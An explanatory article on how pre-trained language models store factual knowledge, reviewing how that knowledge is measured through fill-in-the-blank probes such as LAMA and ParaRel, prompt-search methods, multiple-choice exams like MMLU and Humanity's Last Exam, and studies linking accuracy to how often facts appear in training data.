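# Factual knowledge stored in pre-trained language models: how much there is, which domains it covers, and how it is measured

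## What it means for a language model to store a fact

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation. Large ones run chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and can answer many factual questions, such as where Dante was born, without opening a document or searching the web. The model learns these facts from its training text and stores them only in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Researchers call the facts that a model can produce from its parameters alone its parametric knowledge. They have measured this knowledge since 2019, partly because it helps explain how well models do at other language tasks, and partly because of an early hope that a model might replace a database of facts. In *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of this work, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) counted 44 datasets that researchers had built or used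 to measure it.

### From training text to an answer

Pre-training is the first and longest stage in making a model. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. At each point, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable in future. Some models, such as BERT, a 2018 Google model used in many early tests, instead learn to fill in words hidden within a sentence. Nobody marks which sentences state facts. But as Safavi and Koutra (2021) point out in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, ordinary training text such as Wikipedia contains many plain assertions about the world, and a model trained on enough of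 them can learn some of what they assert.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence". When the model reaches the word "in", it may put most of its probability on "the" or on a year. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make "Florence" slightly more probable in similar contexts. Encyclopedia entries, guidebooks and school essays repeat the fact in different words, and each repetition moves the parameters a little further in the same direction. A user may later ask "Where was Dante born?", a question that may never have occurred in the training text. (Chat models are trained further to answer questions rather than merely continue them.) The model uses its parameters to calculate that "Florence" is the most probable answer, without looking up a record about Dante. A closed-book test gives the model only the question, while an open-book test would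 also supply a page about Dante.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data are public, and added invented passages to the training text. One passage was about a "fortieth government of Mars". Because the facts were fictional, the model could not have learned them from earlier text. After every training step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the missing phrase in a set of test sentences. This probability rose sharply right after the model was trained on the passage, then fell as training continued on other text. When the passage was repeated ten times, a hundred steps apart, the gains accumulated faster than they faded.

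The gain was largest for sentences copied word for word from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for facts that the model had to piece together from several sentences. A version of OLMo with seven billion parameters gained more from each exposure than one with a billion, but a version further along in its training gained no more than an earlier one. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by retainability, which is the gain remaining after a given number of steps divided by the peak gain. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the model is back where it began. If a fact is so rare that retainability falls to 0 before the next mention, the gains never accumulate. This is a plausible reason why models do badly on the long tail, the many facts that people seldom write about. Consistent with this, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that,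 in a version of OLMo trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer.

### What a knowledge base has that a model may lack

The older way to give a machine facts is to write them down one by one in a knowledge base, a curated database of facts in a fixed form. Each fact is usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Safavi and Koutra write *E* for the set of entities and *R* for the set of relations, so every triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) belongs to *E* × *R* × *E*. The best-known public knowledge base is Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia built by volunteers. Most tests that draw on a knowledge base use Wikidata.

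In a knowledge base, Dante's birthplace is a separate entry that anyone can inspect and that can cite its source. An editor can correct it without changing neighbouring entries, and a query for a birthplace nobody has entered returns nothing. A language model guarantees none of this. Its tendency to answer "Florence" is spread over parameters that also serve other facts, with no link to a source page, and researchers who want to correct a single fact must first work out which parameters to alter. If asked for the birthplace of someone who never appeared in the training text, the model still computes probabilities for every token, so it will name some town unless later training has taught it to decline.

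People must design a knowledge base's list of permitted relations by hand and then enter the facts, which takes so much labour that the result is often very incomplete, as Safavi and Koutra note. An empty reply therefore means only that nobody has entered the fact. A language model needs no such design and takes questions in ordinary language, which is why the idea of using one in place of a knowledge base took hold.

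### When a model counts as knowing a fact

Researchers use different standards for saying that a model "knows" a fact. The loosest requires a correct answer to only one wording of the question. It goes back to LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test with which Petroni and colleagues started the field in 2019. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. This model knows the capital of Germany by the loosest standard, but not by a stricter one that requires the right answer across rewordings. The two standards gave very different results for early models like BERT and its relatives, which typically answered paraphrases inconsistently, though additional training aimed at consistency helped a good deal.

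Newer models are more consistent, but they can still miss a question they have answered correctly before when it is repeated or varied. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary tasks in families of closely related prompts. The top five got 96 to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% when every repeat and every variant had to be right. Most of the wrong answers came from visual tasks, so the drop may be a different size for factual questions.

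Recognition is an easier standard. The model is given several candidate answers and has to pick the right one, which it may manage for a fact it would not have produced unprompted. Even a partial hint makes the task easier. Some fill-in-the-blank tests rank only answers of the right type, so for "The smallest country in the world is" the model chooses among countries rather than all the words in its vocabulary.

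A model can also store a fact in its parameters without producing it as an answer. Measurements by Chang and colleagues show how this can happen. Training may make the correct phrase many times more probable but still leave it less probable than some other phrase. A test that scores only the final answer would count this as a failure, just as it would if the fact had never appeared in the training data. To distinguish the two cases, researchers check whether the model can complete the fact in a context like the original text.

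Some would also require the model's other answers to be consistent with the fact. Fierro and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the fact. It also answered that platypuses have fur, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do lay eggs, and the last two answers together imply that a platypus is not a mammal. If knowledge is true belief that contradicts nothing else one believes, the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this if knowledge is belief that leads to correct predictions most of the time, since most mammals lay no eggs, or if knowledge is justified true belief, since its step-by-step explanation of why the platypus counts as a mammal held up. This is a toy example with a handful of questions, but it shows that the same model can count as knowing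 a fact under one definition of knowledge and not under another.

Those readings come from philosophy, where definitions of knowledge are usually meant to exclude lucky guesses. Philosophers disagree about whether that requires justification, coherence with one's other beliefs, or an honest aim at the truth. Engineers mostly want something they can score. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people and found that 54% of the philosophers thought language models do not currently know anything, while 11% thought they do. Among computer scientists, the figures were 31% and 34%. The groups were small, with about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so 11% of the philosophers is about six people. Both groups were more favourable when asked whether models could know things in theory.

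Researchers disagree partly about whether language models have beliefs. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that they do not, because a model generates text by following learned transitions between words, which is not a form of judgment however good the output looks. *The Polite Liar* (2025) agrees, but still treats model outputs as knowledge claims that can be assessed for whether the system had any warrant for them. According to the summary in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Herrmann and Levinstein would ascribe belief to a model under conditions that include accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and not on the basis of a single verbal report.

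Researchers must choose a standard for what counts as storing a fact before they measure how many facts a model stores, because each standard gives a different total for the same model. Safavi and Koutra attribute much of the disagreement in the early literature to each study setting its own target for what a model should know. Much of the debate about a model's inner life can be left for later, since researchers can observe whether a model outputs "Florence" without resolving it.

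### The choices behind a score

Every test needs a source of facts. A designer who takes triples from Wikidata can easily produce thousands of questions, but only about what Wikidata's volunteers have entered. A designer who wants medical or legal facts needs other sources. Convenience and funding have influenced which domains are tested more than any plan has. Of the 44 datasets counted by Youssef and colleagues, eight covered a specialist domain, and six of those were biomedical.

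What a score can show depends on how the questions were chosen. Questions about a random sample of a source's entries let us estimate how much of the source the model can reproduce. When experts write questions to be hard, 40% may be an excellent result, and we can't infer from it what share of the whole field the model has stored.

A model's answer can also depend on how the prompt is worded, whether it is a sentence with a blank, a direct question, or a multiple-choice question. Youssef and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing a prompt's syntax but not its meaning changed the model's answer. One response is to search automatically for the wording that produces the most correct answers. This raises the score, but the gain may come from a prompt that reflects which answers are common in the test rather than from what the model has stored. Such a prompt would favour "Florence"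 for any Italian poet, for example.

Some test formats are harder to grade than others. Early fill-in-the-blank tests checked whether the right word was among the model's top few candidates, so the score depended on how many candidates counted. For multiple choice, a short script can check the letter. Free-text answers need a grader that accepts "Firenze" for "Florence". Because people are slow and expensive, that grader is now usually another language model, called an LLM judge, and its mistakes affect the score.

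The last choice is how to score a model that declines to answer. Plain accuracy counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help. If a test deducts points for errors, a model can score better by declining when it is unsure. The same model can therefore rank high under one scoring rule and low under the other, even though its stored knowledge is the same.

### Two exams compared

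MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) shows how these choices can make a score harder to interpret. Released in September 2020, it has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics, with four options each. For years it was the score that developers quoted first. A model can answer a question correctly in several ways. It may have stored the fact well enough to produce it without seeing the options, or it may only recognize it among them. It may rule out two options and pick one of the other two. Or it may work out the answer, as in a mathematics problem where the question supplies the numbers and the model only has to remember a formula.

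The effect of guessing on a score is easy to estimate. If a model can identify the right option for a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 70% then corresponds to a *k* of 60%, and a score of 25% to a *k* of 0. This formula overestimates *k* when the model can eliminate some options, because its guesses then succeed more than a quarter of the time. It also doesn't separate memory from reasoning. The exam itself has little room left to distinguish the best models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models now exceed 90% on MMLU.

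Their replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 expert-level questions. It is much harder, but it also combines knowledge and reasoning in a single score. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, describes it as a test of both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version, has 500 questions classed as knowledge and 500 classed as reasoning. In the version that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs, models work without tools and write an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. An LLM judge then compares the answer with the official one.

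In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) published the first results. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68% overall, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half. On the knowledge half Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%, a difference of about forty questions that accounts for their entire overall gap, which a combined score alone would not show. Opus 5.5's twenty-point drop from reasoning to knowledge is harder to interpret, because the two sets of 500 questions may not be equally difficult. The exam also includes 272 questions with images. A model that cannot take images receives only the text of these questions but is still graded on all 1,000, so some of its errors occur because it lacks the image, not because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

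## LAMA: fill-in-the-blank tests of facts

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) is a collection of about 51,000 facts, each written as a sentence with a blank for the model to fill. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* to test whether a language model could replace a knowledge base built from text. Building one took a chain of programs that found the names in a text, decided which names meant the same person or place, and recognized the relations between them. Mistakes early in the chain caused errors in the later steps. A model trained on the same text might skip these steps and complete "Dante was born in ___" directly.

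### From a triple to a score

LAMA's facts come from four sources. T-REx is the largest, with 34,039 Wikidata triples from 41 relations, which software matched to sentences in Wikipedia. Google-RE has 5,527 facts about birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, which people extracted from Wikipedia. ConceptNet, a database of common sense, supplies 11,458 facts, such as that ravens can fly. The last 305 come from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test whose questions the researchers rewrote by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

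For T-REx and Google-RE, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation, such as "[subject] was born in ___", and inserted each subject. For ConceptNet, they took an existing sentence that stated the fact and blanked out the object. Every answer had to be a single token, which excluded birthplaces such as New York. With longer answers, the researchers would have had to decide how a model should combine several tokens into one answer, and those decisions would have affected the score.

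The models' vocabularies ranged from about 30,000 tokens for BERT to about 800,000 for ELMo, an earlier model. Ranking the right token first is harder with a larger vocabulary, so every model ranked only the 21,000 or so tokens that all the vocabularies shared. The main measure is precision at 1, the share of facts for which the right token came first. Because the model always gives an answer, this is the same as accuracy. The researchers averaged it within each relation and then across relations.

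One of the T-REx facts is that the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti came from Florence. The template turns it into "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". BERT-large, the larger of two versions of BERT, gave Rome and Florence a probability of about 17% each, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%. Rome was slightly ahead, so the model scored zero for this fact. It would have scored one on precision at 10, which accepts the right token anywhere in the top ten. All five candidates are Italian cities. BERT may have stored something about Conti, or it may only have learned that people with Italian names tend to come from Italian cities. Most later criticism of LAMA is about telling these two possibilities apart.

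### What BERT scored in 2019

Petroni and colleagues compared the models with three baselines. The first always gives the most common answer for the relation. The second is a relation extractor, a program that pulls triples out of text. The researchers gave it sentences known to state the test facts and generous help in matching names. The third, DrQA, is the baseline for SQuAD. It searches Wikipedia and extracts the answer from the pages it finds. The table shows precision at 1, in percent.

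| | Google-RE | T-REx | ConceptNet | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 10.5 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 17.4 |
| BERT-base | 9.8 | 31.1 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| Transformer-XL | 1.6 | 18.3 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| ELMo 5.5B | 3.0 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Most common answer | 4.4 | 22.0 | 4.8 | – |
| Relation extractor with help | 7.6 | 33.8 | – | – |
| DrQA | – | – | – | 37.5 |

BERT-large beat the other language models on every source. It came close to the relation extractor on T-REx and passed it on Google-RE, although the extractor was given the relevant sentences and BERT had only its parameters. On SQuAD, DrQA was far ahead in precision at 1, but its lead in precision at 10 was smaller, 63.5% to 57.1%. Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted from text. They did not compare BERT with a curated knowledge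 base like Wikidata, which supplied the right answers for T-REx.

A baseline that always gives the most common answer got 22% on T-REx, only ten points less than BERT-large. BERT-large's lead varied greatly by type of relation. On capitals, where each country has its own answer, BERT-large got 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%, but capitals make up fewer than 1,000 of the 34,039 facts. On relations where many subjects share an answer, such as place of birth, BERT-large got 34.2% and the baseline 23.9%. On relations where a subject can also have several answers, such as shared borders, BERT-large got 24.3% and the baseline 22.0%.

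Petroni and colleagues also noticed that BERT did better when the answer was common in its training text, but not when the subject was. If BERT were recalling facts about the subject, we would expect it to do better on subjects it had read more about. They warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together, without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

### Searching for better prompts

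LAMA's templates were a first attempt at wording each relation. Petroni and colleagues argued that the score was a lower bound on what a model knows, because a model that misses a fact in one wording may produce it in another. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise this bound. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known triple, and kept the words connecting them as a candidate prompt. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They then tested all the candidates on a separate set of Wikidata triples.

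On T-REx, the best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 43.9%. Changing one word in the prompt for an athlete's position, from "plays in" to "plays at", gained 23 points. But the gain from combining prompts was smaller when Jiang and colleagues gave each distinct answer equal weight, so that French, the right answer to more than half of the native-language questions, counted no more than any other language. By that measure, the combination raised BERT-large only from 25.7% to 30.7%, because much of the improvement had come from common answers.

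In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) dropped the requirement that a prompt make sense to people. Their program puts five or seven placeholder tokens between the subject and the blank. It then repeatedly replaces one of them with whichever token most increases the probability of the right answers in a set of up to 1,000 training facts per relation. For an athlete's position, it produced "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". BERT-base's score rose from 31.1% to 43.3%, and Shin and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT contained more factual knowledge than anyone had estimated. For the relation "is the capital of", however, AutoPrompt found only 40% of the answers, compared with 74% for the hand-written prompt.

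The lower-bound argument works only if the prompt adds no facts of its own. A prompt fitted to hundreds of training facts might add some, even if none of those training facts is in the test. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, looked into this. They first built a stronger method, OptiPrompt, which adjusts the numerical vectors that represent tokens, so its prompts aren't limited to existing words. BERT-base reached 48.6% with OptiPrompt.

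Then they ran the prompt search on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. This network had not been trained on any text, so any right answers had to come from the prompt. OptiPrompt still produced some, mostly by making the network output the relation's most common answer every time. AutoPrompt produced none on this network, but it did produce some when only the token vectors were random.

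Simple word statistics were enough to answer 24.6% of LAMA correctly. Zhong and colleagues got this result with a naive Bayes classifier, which counts which words in a subject's name go with which answers. They trained it on the facts that AutoPrompt used for its search. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and it named the right manufacturer for 62% of products.

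The researchers used this to split the T-REx facts into 10,546 easy ones, which the classifier or a randomized BERT trained on the same facts could predict, and 23,493 hard ones. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on each set, in percent.

| Facts | Hand-written | Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
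| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points over the hand-written prompts on the easy facts and only about 2 on the hard ones, so most of its improvement probably came from its training facts. OptiPrompt gained nearly 9 points on the hard facts, so BERT likely did store some facts that the hand-written prompts had missed. However, Zhong and colleagues caution that subtler patterns in the training facts may make some of the hard facts predictable too.

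### Educated guesses

A model can also guess when the prompt is an ordinary, unoptimized sentence. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid the subject as well as the object, leaving BERT-large with only "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, its answers without the subject correlated at over 0.6 with its answers with the subject. Cao and colleagues describe this as guided guessing, in which the prompt largely determines which answers are likely and the subject moderately influences the choice among them.

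This also explains why some of the best-scoring prompts found in the prompt searches are strange. On questions about where people worked, "was born in" scored 40% and "used to work in" only 11%. The first prompt is about birthplace, but BERT's usual answers to it happen to match the mix of right answers in LAMA much better. Across the prompt methods that Cao and colleagues compared, those with a closer match also scored higher.

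They then built WIKI-UNI, a dataset on which this kind of guessing would not help. It has the same 41 relations as LAMA, but each answer to a relation occurs equally often. The top five answers to a relation cover only 8% of its facts on average, compared with 48% in LAMA. BERT-large's precision at 1 fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its answers had hardly adapted to the new facts, and the five it gave most often for a relation still made up 52% of its predictions.

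Guessing may account for only part of the drop, since a dataset with evenly spread answers also contains more obscure ones. BERT's 16.5% is also well above the 1.7% it would get by always giving the most common answer, so it was using some information about the subjects.

In many cases the clue was just the name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, give the example of two French actors. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose surname sounds Italian. To find out how much of the LAMA score came from such clues, they removed the questions with helpful names and called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

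They used two filters. The first deleted a question if the answer was part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___", which removed 12% of the questions overall and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second applied to questions about people. They prompted BERT for the language, city or country that a person's first name or surname is typical of, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. On the Google-RE and T-REx facts together, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 23.0% and BERT-base's from 29.2% to 20.2%.

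Poerner and colleagues also checked whether the filters had simply left harder facts. They tested a version of BERT in which a vector derived from Wikipedia replaced the subject's name. The vector identified the subject without giving the spelling of its name. At the smaller model size, this version's score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the remaining questions were not much harder for a model that didn't depend on names.

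Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-base scored only 21.8% with the hand-written prompts on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.8%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BERT, because this baseline requires knowing in advance which answers are common in the test. OptiPrompt reached 38.4%, but it too had learned from training facts.

Some of the scores may have an even simpler explanation. According to *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022), Dufter and colleagues suggested that a model picks whichever candidate of the right type is most similar to the subject. This fits the original LAMA results, where BERT tended to do better on facts whose subject and object had similar word vectors.

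Adding examples to the prompt does not solve the problem. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that example queries significantly improved LAMA scores, and takes this as a sign that the plain test underestimates what models know. But Cao and colleagues found that examples mainly show the model what type of answer to give. After "Obama was born in Hawaii", BERT was better at answering with a place, but no better at picking the right one.

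### Negation and misleading words

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, edited the test sentences in ways that a person would easily see either change the correct answer or don't. In one experiment they inserted "not". BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Its top answer stayed the same for 42% of the SQuAD questions and 45% of the T-REx facts in relations where many subjects share an answer, but for only 23% of the facts about capitals. ELMo did worse, with up to 89% of answers unchanged in some relations.

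It's unclear how much this result reveals about stored facts, because almost any city is a correct answer to where somebody was not born, people rarely write such sentences, and LAMA gives a model no way to decline to answer. The result does show that BERT often answered from an association between subject and object and ignored what the sentence said about them.

Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT model from scratch to fill in blanks in artificial sentences, half of them negated. It reproduced about 90% of the facts it had seen, but got only about 20% right when it had to infer a new one, such as that something good is not bad. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labeled them all correctly, so a BERT model could learn negation, though it didn't learn it from filling in blanks.

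In the other experiment, they put a distracting word before the question, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and BERT-large answered "talk". They used only questions that it had answered correctly without the distracting word. For the hardest version, they chose wrong answers that BERT had already ranked fairly high. On T-REx, BERT then got 30% of the capitals and about 60% of the other facts wrong. On Google-RE, it got nearly all the birthplaces wrong. A random word such as "Dinosaurs?" caused far fewer errors, on 13% of the capitals and 22 to 27% of the other T-REx facts.

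A stray word would not mislead a person asked where Munich is, but these distractors were chosen to exploit BERT's uncertainty. The large drops in accuracy suggest that many of BERT's correct answers had only narrowly beaten the alternatives, as Florence narrowly lost to Rome in the Conti example. BERT held up best on capitals, which fits the other evidence that it had really learned them.

### The same fact in other words

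The problem with rewording is easier to measure because the right answer stays the same. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 of the T-REx relations, averaging between eight and nine per relation. Experts wrote or checked every template. To measure consistency, the researchers counted how often the model gave the same answer, right or wrong, to both templates in each possible pair for a relation. They used only relations in which each subject has a single answer, and let the model choose only from the answers that occur for that relation.

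BERT-large gave the same answer to 61% of the pairs. With the template "was born in", it correctly gave the statesman Adriaan Pauw's birthplace as Amsterdam, but it answered Madagascar with "is native to" and Luxembourg with "is a ___-born person". Consistency ranged from 92% for capitals to 44% for ownership.

BERT-large was right on 48.1% of the facts with LAMA's original template, 29.5% with every template, and 65.7% with at least one. A program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent and gets 23.1%, so BERT-large was only six points ahead of it when it had to be right on every template. Counting a fact as stored if any template retrieves it credits BERT-large with about two thirds of the facts, but some of those hits must have been luck, because it had eight or nine attempts at each fact and a short list of candidates.

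Elazar and colleagues also tried to reduce the inconsistency by training BERT-base on three relations, penalizing it for giving different answers to templates that expressed the same fact. On 25 other relations, its consistency rose from 58% to 64%, and the share of facts it got right on every template rose from 27% to 33%. At least part of the inconsistency therefore came from how BERT responded to wording, not from which facts it had stored.

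### How much of the original claim survives

Petroni and colleagues were right that pre-training alone leaves facts in a model's parameters, and that a plain sentence can retrieve some of them. The capitals are the best evidence. BERT-large got about three quarters of them right, there is no common answer it could have repeated to score well, and its consistency and resistance to distractors were highest there. Its score on WIKI-UNI and OptiPrompt's gains on the hard facts also point to some real knowledge beyond capitals.

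The 32% figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on BERT's factual knowledge. It includes lucky guesses and answers that BERT could infer from a name, and it misses some facts that BERT had stored but LAMA's templates failed to elicit.

The comparison with a knowledge base holds up least well. It rested on BERT matching a 2017 relation extractor on a test where guessing alone could earn 22 points. Elazar and colleagues also point out that a knowledge base can return several answers or none, while a model that fills one blank with one word can do neither.

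### Fill-in-the-blank tests for generative models

These results describe models from 2018 and 2019 with at most a few hundred million parameters. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, repeated the ParaRel test with LLaMA, a family of generative models from Meta. They first removed flawed items, such as a games console prototype that had both Sony and Nintendo as its maker. The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, got 75% right with the original template, compared with 48% for BERT-large. But it was right on every template for only 43% of the facts, compared with 29% for BERT-large, and its consistency was 71%, compared with BERT-large's 60%. Within the LLaMA family, each doubling in size added only about one point of consistency.

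Some of the inconsistency came from the test itself. Hagström and colleagues also tried Atlas, a small model that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers. It got 80% right but was only 74% consistent. Certain templates produced awkward sentences like "died at Edinburgh", and all the models were less consistent on those. In other cases, the candidate birthplaces included both Glasgow and Scotland, but the test accepted only one. BERT's poor result on ParaRel probably understates its consistency slightly for the same reasons.

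LAMA has a more basic problem with generative models, which predict the next token and cannot use words that come after a blank. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) therefore instruct the model to name the missing word, usually after showing it a few examples. Their benchmark, BELIEF, has one version for models like BERT and another for generative models. They cite several earlier factual tests for generative models, including BEAR (Wiland et al., 2024), but object that these tests measure accuracy without checking whether answers stay consistent when the wording changes or whether the model's confidence is justified.

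The questions come from the MyriadLAMA dataset. Zhao and colleagues started from LAMA-UHN, which leaves out most of the questions containing names that hint at the answer. They wrote five templates for each of the 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and checked the results by hand. They also added alternative names for the subjects and accepted different names for the same answer, such as "UK" and "Britain". This turned 24,643 prompts into about 6.5 million.

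With so many wordings, the three BERT models tested gave the same answer to both prompts in only 15 to 17% of pairs. BERT-large had reached a far higher 61% on ParaRel, but here the models chose from their whole vocabulary and the wordings differed more. The models were also overconfident. On average, the probability they gave to their top answer exceeded their accuracy by 10 to 22 percentage points.

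The results for Llama-3-8B, a generative model from 2024, depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. It gave matching answers to only 2% of prompt pairs with no examples, and to 40% with four examples in the same template as the question. Accuracy was about 52% when the four examples came from any relation and about 69% when they came from the same relation as the question. The model's parameters were the same each time, so these differences can't reflect how much it had stored. The examples may have helped mainly by showing what kind of answer to give, as Cao and colleagues had found with BERT. Llama-3-8B was somewhat underconfident in all these conditions.

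Zhao and colleagues also found that bigger models recalled more facts, and that training a model to follow instructions, as is done with all chat models, made it recall fewer. Other researchers have adapted the older tests to particular fields and languages. There is a biomedical version of LAMA, and *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 languages and found that models were even less consistent in those languages than in English.

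Most newer tests of factual knowledge use direct or multiple-choice questions, and wording still affects the results. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Models with one to eight billion parameters lost about 12 to 13% in accuracy. Frontier models, the most capable available, also lost accuracy, though the paper describes those gaps as small.

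## PopQA and other tests of rare facts

In LAMA, the model fills in one missing word, whereas in most later tests it writes an answer to a direct question. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used the later format to test whether a model without access to documents could compete with systems that search for the answer. They called this task closed-book question answering.

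### Larger models answer more questions

Roberts and colleagues tested T5, a Google model pre-trained to restore missing stretches of text, in sizes from 220 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained each size further on question-answer pairs from a dataset, then tested it on new questions from the same dataset. The datasets were Natural Questions and WebQuestions, whose questions come from web searches, and TriviaQA, whose questions come from quiz leagues. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly, apart from capitals, articles and punctuation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

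| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| T5, 11 billion, extra training | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

For the last row, the researchers trained T5 to restore names and dates hidden in Wikipedia sentences. The best system that searched documents scored 41.5% on Natural Questions, clearly ahead of T5, and 42.4% on WebQuestions, where T5 was close.

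Exact matching underestimated T5's accuracy on Natural Questions. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that exact matching had marked wrong and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Most of the others were correct but worded differently from the reference answer or missing from the reference list. The remaining questions couldn't be answered without knowing when they were asked. Correcting for these problems raised T5's estimated accuracy from about 36% to 58%.

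Training questions contain facts too, so the extra training on questions raises the same doubt as the prompt searches on LAMA about whether the model learned the facts in pre-training. But accuracy on held-out questions usually stopped improving after a few hundred steps, which suggests that T5 was mainly learning how to answer and that most of the facts came from pre-training.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

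T5's scores don't show which facts a larger model gains. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) investigated this by running an entity linker, which identifies the person, place or thing each name refers to, on 2.1 terabytes of text used to train language models. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

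A document that mentions both Dante and Florence need not say that he was born there. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts are therefore rough, but they predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions when ten documents mentioned both entities and over 55% when ten thousand did. Separate counts of the documents that mention Dante and those that mention Florence also predicted accuracy overall, but not for questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents.

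Questions about rare facts do not seem to be harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the pre-training data. GPT-Neo models were also most accurate on these questions when given the right paragraph.

The researchers also tested directly whether relevant documents cause the higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (one to ten, ten to a hundred, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained, about 70% of C4. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little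 difference on questions with few, which both models answered badly. This is good evidence that the documents cause the higher accuracy, but because the researchers deleted all of a question's documents at once, they didn't measure how much each additional document helps.

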